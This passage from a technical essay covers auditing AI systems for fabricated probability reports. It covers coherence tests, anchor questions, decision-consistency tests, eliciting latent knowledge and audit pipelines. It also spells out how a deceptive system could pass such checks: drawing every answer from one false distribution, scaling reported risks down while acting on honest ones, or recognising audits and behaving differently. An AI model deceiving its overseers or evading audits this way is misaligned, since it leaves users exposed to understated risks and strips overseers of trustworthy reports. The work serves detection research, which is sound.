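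It is unknown how much real inconsistency comes from this source. The gaps between formats fit the theorem, but Dragonevskiy noticed this after seeing the data and does not count it as a test. A training experiment gives some indirect support. The average profit across formats was 0.116 for a small model trained only to answer correctly. It was 0.137 after adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, and 0.041 after adding a further penalty for inconsistent answers. Inconsistency between formats can therefore persist because training does not penalise it, whatever originally caused it.

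### A matched comparison

These causes are too varied for a tester to measure and subtract each one. It is better to compare two sets of questions that differ only in whether the system has a reason to misreport. Rounding, noise, weak reasoning and sensitivity to wording should affect both sets. The tester then measures the *excess incoherence*, which is how much farther the answers are from coherence when the system has a reason to misreport.

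Investigators of research fraud have used comparisons in a similar way. *Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) describes two cases in psychology that began with suspicious published statistics. In one experiment, the average amount of hot sauce that participants served differed by about 115% between two conditions, while the standard deviations differed by only 2%. Across the whole paper, only 15 of 100,000 simulations produced standard deviations as similar as the reported ones.

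The improbable statistic might have come from some unusual property of the measures, so Simonsohn looked at other researchers' papers that used similar methods, and found far more variation. He also found the same anomaly in other papers by the original paper's lead author. He then used the raw data to rule out reporting errors.

For an AI system, a tester can build the comparison in advance. Suppose a shopping assistant answers 14 linked questions about how long a laptop will last, each in a separate session. Every prompt mentions that the assistant's operator earns a commission, on that laptop in the motive version and on a desk lamp in the neutral version. The neutral version needs a note too, because even a remark about coffee raised incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment. Both versions also need the same number of answers per question, because noise tends to increase the measured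 distance, and collecting fewer answers in one version could be enough to create an excess.

The tester repeats this for 40 laptops. If the object of the commission makes no difference, either version is equally likely to be the less coherent one for each laptop. If the motive version is less coherent for 30 or more of the 40, chance is a poor explanation, since that would happen only about 0.1% of the time. (Someone who audits many systems would need a stricter standard.)

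In this example, the tester can also compare the answers directly. If the reported chance of the laptop failing within two years drops whenever its sale earns a commission, that is evidence of misreporting, even if both sets of answers are perfectly coherent. Excess incoherence is more useful when the motive to misreport depends on the subject, as when a system forecasts its own developer's safety record and a rival's. The right answers for the two companies may differ, so the tester can't compare them directly, but can compare how coherent each set is. Matching the sets then requires judgement. They need the same links and similar levels of uncertainty, since Jev's answers, for example, were far less consistent near 50% than near 0 or 100%.

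Even a well-matched comparison works only if the note supplies a motive and nothing else. A commission could be evidence about a laptop if sellers pay higher commissions on products that customers avoid, and an honest system might take that into account in some answers but not others. Mentioning money might also disrupt the system's reasoning without making it favour the operator. The direction of the conflict can help rule out these explanations, because reports distorted to help sales should make early failure look too unlikely relative to the other answers.

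The neutral answers must also be mostly honest, because a system that fabricates equally in both versions will produce no excess. A system that answers every question in the motive version from a single false distribution will also produce no excess.

Nobody knows how often excess incoherence comes from fabrication. Finding out would require testing the comparison on systems known to be honest or dishonest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label either way, and that the proposed workarounds seem useful but insufficient on their own. A tester could order a model to misreport and see whether the comparison detects it, but a model following that order may make different errors from one that misreports because of an incentive.

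## False reports that pass, and what can catch them

To catch a system that draws every answer from one false distribution, a tester needs evidence besides the reports, such as a known answer or a decision the system made.

### Why one false distribution always passes

Let *Q* be any probability distribution over the atoms, however far it is from what the system's processing supports. Suppose the system reports *Q*(A) when asked about an event A, and *Q*(A and B)/*Q*(B) when asked about A given B, provided *Q*(B) > 0. The weights in *Q* then reproduce every report, so the incoherence distance is zero.

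So no Dutch book exists, and every relaxation accepts these reports too. Asking another question only adds another answer that comes from *Q*.

Suppose a system assesses whether a chemical plant will have a harmful leak next year, and whether the plant's sensors will give a warning. Its processing supports a probability of 0.30 for harm, 0.8 for a warning if there is harm, and 0.2 for a warning if there is not. The system instead reports 0.05 for harm, keeps the two conditional probabilities unchanged, and calculates everything else from these three numbers. For a warning, it reports 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23.

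| Question | What the processing supports | What the system reports |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Warning, given harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Warning, given no harm | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Warning | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Harm and warning | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Harm without warning | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Warning without harm | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Harm, given warning | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The four rows directly above the bottom row are the atoms, the combinations of harm and warning. They add up to 1 in both columns, and every other entry follows from them, so no coherence test can show which column contains the honest reports. A less careful system might lower the probability of harm to 0.05 but still report 0.38 for a warning. That set would fail the test because the other three reports imply a warning probability of 0.23.

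The same method works for any other event *E*. If *P* stands for the honest probabilities, the system reports

$$Q(E)=0.05\,P(E\mid\text{harm})+0.95\,P(E\mid\text{no harm}).$$

To answer any of the questions, the AI needs two honest conditional probabilities and one false number. If the questions are asked in separate sessions, it has to use the same false number in each. If it used 0.10 for harm in one session, it would report 0.26 for a warning there instead of 0.23. But the false number would be the same in every session if training had fixed it or an operator had put it in hidden instructions.

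Real systems' probabilities are rarely perfectly coherent, so a lie of this kind would probably contain their usual errors, which a tester has to allow for anyway.

### Why hard checking does not make lying hard

Checking an arbitrary list of reports is NP-complete, and the hard part is finding a distribution that fits them. This liar starts with a distribution, so it can keep its answers consistent without having to find one.

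Suppose the events are a leak and 49 possible warning signs. The false model treats the signs as independent of one another, both given a leak and given no leak. It needs 99 numbers, one for the leak and two for each sign. The system can then compute the probability that any group of signs all appear with at most 98 multiplications and one addition. A tester who doesn't know how the system works may have to search about $10^{15}$ atoms, and would then find that the answers are coherent.

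The difficulty does hinder a system that lies one question at a time. Before each new answer, it would have to work out the range of probabilities that its earlier answers allow, which can be as hard as the exact test. It would also need to see those earlier answers, which it can't do if each question is asked in a separate session.

A simple false model has a different weakness, which is that it may leave out real dependencies. If two sensors share a power supply, they tend to fail together, and a model that treats them as independent will understate the chance that both stay silent. A coherence test won't catch this mistake, but a tester who knows about the power supply can. Honest systems simplify too, so the mistake alone would not prove fabrication.

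### Systems that report what a person would believe

A coherent false distribution can arise without any plan to deceive. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe how ordinary training could produce one. They ask how developers could get an AI system to report facts it has worked out but people cannot observe. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. The developers add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on answers from people who watch the videos.

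Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened. But if a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

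Christiano, Cotra and Xu represent the person's beliefs as a Bayes net, a network of linked variables that defines one joint distribution. A simulator that calculates correctly from this network gives coherent answers about the diamond, the camera and the thief, so it passes for the same reason as the system in the leak example. Real people are less consistent, and a faithful simulation of someone who commits the conjunction fallacy would commit it too and could fail the test. Training the simulator to pass would remove those failures without making it more honest.

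Developers could also look for inconsistency across situations, for example by comparing two nearly identical scenes, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. A reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could notice it is probably a human simulator. A joint realizability test cannot make this comparison, because no law of logic links what happens in two separate scenes. Christiano and colleagues see some promise in the idea because a dishonest reporter could not predict which other scenes the developers would compare. There are exponentially many, so honest answers might take the least computation.

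Their objection is that a reporter could learn to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply". They suspect this is always possible, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. It might also take little computation, because the amount needed depends mostly on the person's model of the world, which can be much simpler than the predictor's. They call this argument "very far from watertight", and think some check might still give honest reporters a large advantage. But if the questions are all about a single scene, a reporter can always pass by answering them from one false distribution.

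A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator, which reports what a person watching the camera would believe, gives the same answers in both. Developers would therefore reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. This tests for the right difference, but a tester who can only send questions to a finished system usually can't construct such pairs.

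*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the human-simulator objection into theorems. In the paper, an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if the system considers it the most probable answer. The theorems cover any evaluator that rewards the answers it believes, not just a person.

Their first theorem covers an evaluator whose mistakes during training the system can learn to predict. Every system that earns the best possible reward in all circumstances then reports what the evaluator would believe. The second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor one equally capable system over another, it may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer might label code correctly throughout training but miss subtle faults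 in code written to fool reviewers. A system that predicts faults and one that predicts the engineer's verdict would earn the same reward during training.

Adding a coherence test to the reward would not distinguish those two systems if the engineer's beliefs were coherent. But the second theorem shows only that a dishonest system is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't apply to a method that favours honest systems for some other reason, such as evidence about their internal workings.

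### Anchor questions

An *anchor question* is one whose right answer or well-supported probability the tester knows independently of the system. Suppose records from comparable plants show that sensors give a warning in 38% of all years and in 20% of years without a leak. Let *h* be the probability of harm and *s* the probability of a warning given harm. Then

$$0.38=s\,h+0.2\,(1-h),\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{0.18}{s-0.2}.$$

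Since *s* cannot be more than 1, false alarms can account for at most 20 of the 38 percentage points of warnings. Leaks must account for at least the other 18, so *h* must be at least 0.18/0.8 = 0.225. The false report of 0.05 is therefore impossible, whatever else the system reports.

The result depends on which probabilities the tester can anchor.

| Anchored probabilities | Possible values for harm | How a report of 0.05 could pass |
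|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | Report 0.23 for a warning |
| Warning (0.38) | 0 to 1 | Raise "warning, given no harm" to 0.358 |
| Warning (0.38); warning, given harm (0.8) | 0 to 0.475 | Raise "warning, given no harm" to 0.358 |
| Both conditionals (0.8 and 0.2) | 0 to 1 | Report 0.23 for a warning |
| Warning (0.38); warning, given no harm (0.2) | 0.225 to 1 | It cannot |
| All three | 0.30 | It cannot |

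If the tester anchors only the overall chance of a warning, the system can avoid detection by changing a conditional probability. It can keep reporting 0.05 for harm, report the correct 0.38 for a warning, and attribute the extra warnings to faulty sensors. Anchoring the false-alarm rate as well prevents this, but the system can still understate the risk by reporting 0.225 and claiming that every leak triggers a warning. The tester has to anchor the probability of a warning given a leak too to recover the honest 0.30.

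For a tester worried about understated risk, the sensors' false-alarm rate is more useful than their leak-detection rate. Combined with the overall warning rate, the false-alarm rate gives a minimum probability of harm, while the detection rate gives only a maximum. With more events, the tester can enter the anchors as fixed values in the bounding programme and calculate the range of values still possible for any other answer.

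Anchors have to be linked to the suspicious report, because a system can answer general-knowledge questions honestly without risking exposure of its false report on leaks. Linked anchors work even if the system recognises them, because the tester can see directly when an answer is wrong, and correct answers limit what the system can report about harm.

The tester's own figures are often uncertain. Suppose the overall warning rate could be anywhere from 35% to 41%, and the false-alarm rate anywhere from 15% to 25%. The lowest possible value for harm comes from combining 35% with 25%, which gives 0.10/0.75, or about 0.13. This bound is much weaker than 0.225, but it still rules out 0.05.

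A harder problem is that the records describe plants in general, while the system may have information about this one. If the plant has just replaced its sensors, an honest probability of a warning could be well below 0.38. Testing many plants helps, because their differences should average out if the records are representative. Suppose the system reports on 400 independent plants, its probabilities for a warning average 23%, and warnings occur at 38% of the plants. The 15-point gap is more than six standard errors. This tests calibration rather than coherence, and the tester can run it without learning which plants leaked.

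A wrong answer to an anchor question may only show ignorance. The evidence of fabrication is stronger if the system gives the right warning and false-alarm rates in other sessions and still reports 0.05 for harm. It then had the information that rules out its own report, although it may have failed to combine it.

### Implied conditionals

A tester without exact figures can sometimes still recognise an absurd claim. In an example from FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, an AI forecaster gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These reports are coherent, because the narrower event has the lower probability. But they imply an 87.5% chance (7/8) that Austria would be among the countries invaded if Russia invaded any European country other than Ukraine.

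Whenever a system reports probabilities for an event and for a part of it, a tester can calculate the implied conditional probability without asking more questions. The system may not have taken that conditional into account when it produced its numbers.

FutureSearch, which builds and evaluates AI forecasters, has automated the idea. A reviewing model looks for implausible combinations among an agent's forecasts and adjusts them, using only questions that the agent could already have seen. FutureSearch measures inconsistency by how far the review moves the forecasts, in percentage points per question. Across nine agents, this ranged from 0.96 for one built on Claude Opus 5, which was also the most accurate, to 2.04 for one built on Claude Sonnet 5, which was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

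The adjusted forecasts were more accurate for all nine agents, with Brier scores improving by 0.0003 to 0.0031. The improvement was statistically significant for four of them. The reviewer's sense of what is plausible therefore seems to be informative, though the gains are small.

It is less clear that consistency checks would expose a deliberate liar. FutureSearch argues that forecasts can be consistent but wrong only if each is defensible by itself and all of them err together, which takes effort. That is plausible for agents that research each question separately, but in the leak example, one false number is enough to make all the errors consistent. FutureSearch also measured ordinary forecasting agents with no reason to mislead, so the link between consistency and accuracy may not hold for a system that deliberately reports a false distribution.

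In the leak example, the reports imply a 17% chance of a leak after a warning, but the system's processing supports 63%. An engineer who has seen many warnings followed by leaks might reject the 17%. Someone without that experience would have no reason to, especially since the system still reports that leaks trigger warnings 80% of the time. An unusual conditional probability can also be honest. If the forecaster had found evidence of a plan to invade Austria in particular, 7% and 8% could both be reasonable.

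### Comparing reports with decisions

A system that understates a risk may still act on the honest probability. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether a system's stated probabilities could explain its choices. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate sessions, and compared both with what turned out to be true.

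One requirement is *sufficiency*, which means that once we know the system's stated probability, its decision should not help us predict the outcome any better. Suppose a system reports a 5% risk of a leak at each of 200 plants but recommends closing 50 of them. Leaks then occur at 30 of those 50 plants and at 10 of the other 150. The stated risks were identical, so they cannot explain why the system picked out the more dangerous plants, and its decisions must have used information that its reports left out.

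The other requirement is that decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With only two choices, a system should never become less likely to close a plant as its stated risk of a leak increases. With more choices, the options compete with one another, so the test uses a linear programme to check whether each option could have a fixed value, relative to the others, that would make the overall pattern move in one direction.

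Yamin and colleagues allow the system to have any preferences over actions and outcomes and to choose partly at random, so the tester doesn't need to know its preferences or assume that it always makes the best choice. They prove that both requirements hold exactly when such a decision-maker, with the stated probabilities as its real beliefs, could have produced the observed behaviour.

The researchers tested four model settings on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each task used 200 cases with five repetitions. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. To measure how much the decisions revealed beyond the stated probability, they trained a statistical model to predict the true condition from that probability, then added the decision as a second input.

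| Model | Tasks that failed sufficiency | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | Tasks with a clear consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4 of 4 | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4 of 4 | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 of 4 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4 of 4 | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

All 16 combinations of model and task failed sufficiency, so the stated probabilities never captured everything the decisions revealed. The effect was usually modest, except for Llama 4 Scout. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, the uncertainty in the average reduction included zero. Decisions clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations. Another six were compatible with a consistent direction but did not establish one, and Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated it.

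Some of these failures could be unintentional. If a system's processing supports 32% in one case and 38% in another, and it rounds both to 35%, its decisions may still differ between the two, in which case the decision adds information beyond the stated probability. Random variation in the stated probability would have the same effect.

A system that lies can also pass the test. Suppose it always reports a sixth of the honest risk, so 30% becomes 5% and 60% becomes 10%, but acts on the honest figure. The honest figure can be worked out from the report, so the decision adds no information beyond the report. The decisions also move in the right direction as the reports rise. The system therefore looks sincere but extremely cautious, and the test allows any degree of caution.

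To catch this, the tester needs to know what the system stands to lose. If a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a $10 million loss, it is worth buying only when the risk of that loss is above 10%. A system that cares only about the money contradicts itself if it buys the precaution while reporting a 5% risk. Such assumptions about what a system values are hard to justify for language models, so Yamin and colleagues avoid them. They acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass their test.

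Even so, checking decisions can make some lies harder to keep up. To match its actions to a false report, a system may have to skip a precaution that it has reason to take. A coherence test doesn't require it to give up any precautions.

The study also compared the decision tests with a check of the law of total probability that used another patient characteristic as the unknown. On this check, the models usually had much larger errors than a statistical model trained on the real frequencies. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check, so neither test can replace the other.

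### Whether training would produce a coherent liar

So far, we have assumed that the liar exists. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a particular way of training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous liar. They propose a system that only predicts, and give requirements for its training but no finished algorithm.

In their scheme, developers convert each source into a record of who claimed what, unless it is a direct measurement, a computation or a proof. They train the *Predictor* to match the probabilities a Bayesian reasoner would reach from this fixed dataset, and never reward it for what happens after it releases an answer. A *guardrail* uses the Predictor's own estimates to judge how much releasing an answer would increase the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

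A Predictor is dangerous if its answers would raise the log-odds of a particular harm by more than a set limit, despite the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many underestimates of risk, or very large ones. The Predictor would have to underestimate harm on a series of guardrail questions, in a way that kept the same harmful course of events going.

Their theorem groups all possible Predictors by training loss, which measures how far they are from the honest target. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply the share in a group. Then at every stage of training,

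$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

The bound holds because the dangerous share of each group after training is at most *C* × *R*, and the average over all groups cannot be higher. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the bound would be 1, so it would rule nothing out.

The argument for a small *R* is that coordination is improbable. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm to 100 users would require 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They use this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

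The full safety argument rests on these assumptions:

- The harm requires many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones. Harm from an ordinary honest mistake is outside the argument.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss before training starts.
- Training does not greatly increase their share at any level of loss.
- The training process contains no signal that favours a Predictor for the effects of its answers, which rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results.
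- Training gives enough weight to questions about harm.
- The starting assumptions are neutral, and nobody has selected the data to steer the result.
- The honest probabilities recognise the danger, and a guardrail that used them would keep the total risk acceptable over the whole deployment. Many small permitted risks could otherwise add up.
- Withholding an answer is the safe choice.

The argument depends mainly on the rarity assumption, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge nobody has formally established for specific scenarios. The leak example shows why it is open to doubt. One false number can produce all 10,000 errors, so counting them separately can make a dangerous Predictor look almost impossible when it isn't. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 untrained networks, a single internal quantity pushed down every estimate of harm. The dangerous share would then be about one in 10,000,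 not $10^{-20000}$.

Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that widespread errors would tend to change a Predictor's loss and so put it in a different group. But their bound needs dangerous Predictors to be rare in every group, including those with high loss. A technical appendix derives extreme rarity from the geometry of a space with roughly one dimension per question, with the caveat that the result can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that many Predictors share. Whether real networks share such directions is an empirical question.

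They also concede that their scheme only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. It requires the Predictor to explain itself in plain language and penalises inconsistent probabilities in those explanations, but some internal information may not translate into words. They reply that hidden information becomes dangerous only if it leads to coordinated underestimates, which the theorem already covers, though this reply depends on the rarity assumption.

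Friedl and colleagues state that their impossibility results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the earlier version of this proposal. The two papers share an author, Francis Rhys Ward. They are compatible because Friedl and colleagues prove that certain kinds of training can produce a dishonest system, while the other paper argues that a particular kind rarely would.

### Why rarity does not help detection

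The theorem from Bengio and colleagues is about what training is likely to produce. It doesn't give testers a way to recognise a dangerous Predictor, and it doesn't apply to systems built differently. Their Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, and they exclude training that rewards a system for its effects on people or the world. Developers of today's chat models commonly start from a pretrained model and use that kind of training.

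Researchers could look for evidence against the rarity assumption by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the assumption for that design, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, finding none would not confirm it, because the search might have missed them. The search would also need something other than a coherence test to identify dangerous Predictors, since a dangerous Predictor that is coherent would pass.

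Passing a coherence test can even slightly raise the probability that a system is a coherent liar. Suppose that one system in a million is a coherent liar and all the others are honest, but only half of the honest ones pass a demanding test. Every coherent liar passes, so about two in a million of the systems that pass are liars. The risk remains tiny only because liars were so rare before the test.

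## Using the tests at scale

An auditor who monitors deployed systems may have to run millions of joint tests and decide which failures a person should review. Collecting the answers and running the tests can require few resources, but it is hard to find a few fabricated sets of probabilities among the many that fail through honest error.

### A pipeline and its cost

Suppose an auditor tests a million sets of questions. Each set has 14 questions about one quantity divided into four bins, and each question goes to a fresh session.

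1. *Check every set.* The auditor asks each question once and runs the local checks, such as whether an event and its complement add up to 1. These also expose recording faults early. For sets this small, the exact test is cheap enough to run on everything. Kotawala's software takes about a millisecond to find the nearest coherent answers to a set, so a million sets would take about 17 minutes.
2. *Test selected sets together.* The auditor forms 1,000 groups of ten quantities and asks about every combination of bins for each of the 45 pairs in a group, which takes 720 more questions per group. The exact test would involve 1,048,576 atoms, but the moment matrix has only 41 rows. The auditor should choose these groups by what is at stake or at random. Choosing sets that have already failed would miss the conflicts that only a larger test can find.
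3. *Repeat the failures.* Suppose 50,000 sets fail. The auditor collects 16 new answers to each question and judges the set on those alone. The original answers are a biased sample, because the auditor selected them for conflicting and some did so by chance.
4. *Send what remains to people.* A reviewer confirms that the questions are linked as intended, reads the Dutch book to see which answers conflict, and looks for outside evidence, such as anchor questions or the system's decisions.

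| Stage | Sets involved | New answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every set | 1,000,000 | 14,000,000 |
| Test selected sets together | 10,000, in groups of ten | 720,000 |
| Repeat the failures | 50,000 | 11,200,000 |
| Human review | Whatever still fails | Few |

The total is about 26 million answers, roughly 70 times as many as Andrews and Sarkar collected for their study. They needed 4,744 retries for 345,500 requests, mostly because of rate limits and provider errors, so an auditor should allow for about 1% more requests.

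The price depends almost entirely on the system. Li and colleagues paid $0.076 for 3,360 answers from Jev, and at that rate 26 million answers would cost about $590. At one cent per answer, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length, the same 26 million would cost $260,000. The auditor can shorten the third stage by repeating only the questions in the Dutch book, but may then miss a second conflict in the same set.

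### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 0.1% of the million sets contain fabricated reports. The automatic stages together flag 30% of those sets and 1% of the honest ones.

| | Fabricated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 9,990 | 10,290 |
| Not flagged | 700 | 989,010 | 989,710 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 300 of the 10,290 flags, about 3%, are correct. Reviewing all the flags at half an hour each would take one person nearly three years.

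Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. If the pipeline caught all 1,000 fabricated sets, 9% of the flags would be right. If it still caught only 300 but the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, 23% would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.03%.

At a given threshold, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the problem is. Kotawala tested an alarm on 1,770 groups of forecasts with known outcomes, measuring the problem by how much money a bettor would lose by relying on incoherent answers. The alarm caught 91% of the most costly quarter of groups and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the rest, so about nine in ten flags were correct. If only one group in a thousand had been costly, about 3% of flags would have been correct at the same two rates.

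An auditor could use a language model to screen the flags before people see them, but the model may misjudge honest sources as lying. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested whether three open models could use a verified record to judge if a source had reported rewards honestly. They recognised 93% to 100% of lying sources, but only 42% to 84% of honest ones. If screening matched the 84% result, it would leave about 280 true flags and 1,560 false ones, so 15% of the remaining flags would be right. If it matched the 42% result, only 5% would be right.

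### Repeated failures by one system

Repeated failures help identify fabrication when a few systems account for most of it. Suppose the million sets come from 1,000 systems with 1,000 sets each, and one system fabricates in all of its sets. The fabricated share is still 0.1%. If failures are independent, an honest system fails about 10 of its sets and the fabricating system about 300. The chance that a given honest system fails 30 or more sets is below one in a million.

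Even two or three failures would be strong evidence. A fabricating system is 30 times as likely as an honest one to fail any given set (30% versus 1%), so each failure multiplies the odds of fabrication by 30. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to 30 to 999 after one failure, and reach 900 to 999 after two.

But failures by one honest system are often correlated. Suppose 2% of honest systems have a quirk that makes them fail half of all sets, and the other honest systems never fail. The overall false-alarm rate is still 1%, but about 20 honest systems fail 500 sets each, which is more than the fabricating system does.

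| Sets tested, all failed | Chance of fabrication if failures are independent | Chance of fabrication if 2% of honest systems have the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 47% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 96% | 1.1% |

In the last column, each further failure makes fabrication less likely, because a system with the quirk fails more often than the fabricating one. This is an extreme case, but a weaker link between failures also limits what an auditor can learn. If the failures of any two sets from the same system have a correlation of ρ, then *n* sets reveal as much about its usual failure rate as

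$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent sets. With ρ = 0.05, 1,000 sets are worth about 20 independent ones, and no number of sets is worth more than that.

Real systems have shared errors. Jev's average error on a label and its negation was 6.4 points, mostly in one direction, with totals averaging 5.4 points too high. Li and colleagues found that the violations were about five times as large as repeat noise alone would produce. Different products can also share a quirk if they use the same underlying model.

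The matched comparison described earlier corrects for a stable quirk, because a system with the quirk also fails half of the neutral sets and so shows no excess failures.

### Training a system to pass

A developer may want to train a system to be coherent even if no one is auditing it. Andrews proposes using the size of the Dutch book as a penalty in training. Andrews and Sarkar add that the linear programme scores a whole set of answers exactly, which could make the training signal less noisy than a learned reward model's.

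In September 2026, Dragonevskiy reported experiments with this kind of training in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. The first experiment trained two versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. One was trained only to answer factual questions. Training for the other added a penalty equal to the sure profit a bettor could make from its answers to a claim and its negation, or to the same claim in two formats. On new claims, the median profit from negations was 0.237 before training. It fell to 0.003 with the penalty and rose to 0.331 without it.

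However, two of the four runs with the penalty collapsed, and the model did no better than chance on questions that required chaining facts together. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model answered 50% to everything. In the other, it gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but no longer matched the truth. Both are easy ways to avoid the penalty, which depends only on whether the answers fit together.

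The next experiment added a calibration term, a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the median profit from negations averaged 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained only on facts. Eight runs met the standard for stability, one narrowly missed it and one clearly got worse. These runs also used a weaker coherence penalty, but four runs at the original strength did well too, so the calibration term probably prevented the collapse. Used alone, the calibration term reduced the median profit from 0.282 to 0.118.

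The same settings were less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. The median profit from negations fell to zero, but in one of four runs accuracy on facts dropped to 51%. This drop did not occur in four exploratory runs with adjusted settings.

Dragonevskiy also found that the larger model's apparent coherence before any of this training could be misleading, because the model was nearly certain almost everywhere. For every type of question, at least nine in ten answers were below about 5% or above about 95%. A model that gives a claim a probability near 100% and its negation a probability near 0% is coherent even if it is guessing. SmolLM3, a model from another family, was much more confident about real subjects than about invented ones, as a model should be if it can detect gaps in its knowledge. An auditor should therefore check confidence as well as coherence, especially on questions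 where an honest answer is close to 50%.

Training like this weakens the test as evidence about honesty because it rewards a system for making its answers fit together, and a system can do that perfectly by drawing them all from a single false distribution. Suppose training cuts both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to a tenth. The pipeline then produces 30 true flags and 999 false ones. Still, 3% of the flags are correct, as before, but 970 fabricated sets now go undetected instead of 700.

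Keeping some questions out of training would not fully protect the test. Dragonevskiy trained a second kind of model, Phi-3.5, and tested it with a phrasing of negation that was not used in training. The median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the version trained without the coherence penalty. This is good news for a developer who wants general coherence, but it also means that secret questions of a similar kind may lose much of their power.

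A developer could instead train for accuracy and reserve the coherence test for audits. Andrews cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced a model's violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, although the training did not target consistency. The test would still find fewer failures, but the training would have rewarded true answers.

### Repairing the answers and losing the evidence

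Another way to make a system coherent is to leave the model unchanged and move its answers to the nearest coherent set before anyone uses them. As explained earlier, the Euclidean version of this correction always reduces total squared error, provided that the assumed links between the events are right. In Kotawala's data, it lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.018 across the 1,770 groups with known outcomes. The quarter of groups farthest from coherence improved by 0.054, while the half closest to it barely changed.

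For disjunctions, the correction may have made the forecasts slightly worse (by 0.0027, which could be chance). Kotawala attributes this to a few cases where the recorded outcomes broke the assumed link, so the guarantee no longer applied.

A lower squared error also doesn't guarantee more correct yes/no answers. When Dragonevskiy corrected an untrained model's answers, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for claims and their negations but fell by 3.3 points for pairs of paraphrases. If a true claim gets 55% in one wording and 25% in another, the correction moves both to 40%. The total squared error falls from 0.765 to 0.72, but the number of correct answers falls from one to zero because both probabilities are now below 50%.

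Every corrected set of probabilities passes the test, which is a problem for auditors. If a system reports 60% for rain and 60% for no rain, the correction changes both to 50%. It does the same to reports of 40% and 40%, and it leaves an honest 50% and 50% unchanged, so anyone who sees only the corrected numbers cannot tell these cases apart. In the earlier example with 14 questions, the correction raises the understated risk in the lowest bin from 0.05 to 0.13. This helps the user, since the honest figure was 0.15, but it removes the conflict that could have led an auditor to the altered answer.

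A product can correct its answers even when they go to separate users, by running the related questions in the background. An outside tester would then see only the corrected answers. The operator should therefore store the original answers, with their prompts and times, before any correction, and give auditors access to them. Kotawala recommends that operators report the distance from coherence alongside the usual calibration measures.

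Audits can also provide weaker evidence if a system recognises that it is being tested and answers differently. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from a benchmark for lying looked like prompts they would meet in real use. The newer, larger models mostly answered that they didn't. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. A low failure rate in an obvious audit may therefore be a poor guide to how a system behaves in ordinary use. Questions that resemble normal requests provide better evidence, though an auditor can't be sure that the system hasn't recognised them as a test.

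### What validation would require

The 30% detection rate used above is an assumption. To measure the real rate, an auditor would need systems known to misreport from evidence other than a coherence test, and honest systems with similar ordinary errors. The examples would have to include both altered answers and numbers invented question by question, since the detection rate should differ greatly between them. The auditor would also have to set the threshold before seeing the results.

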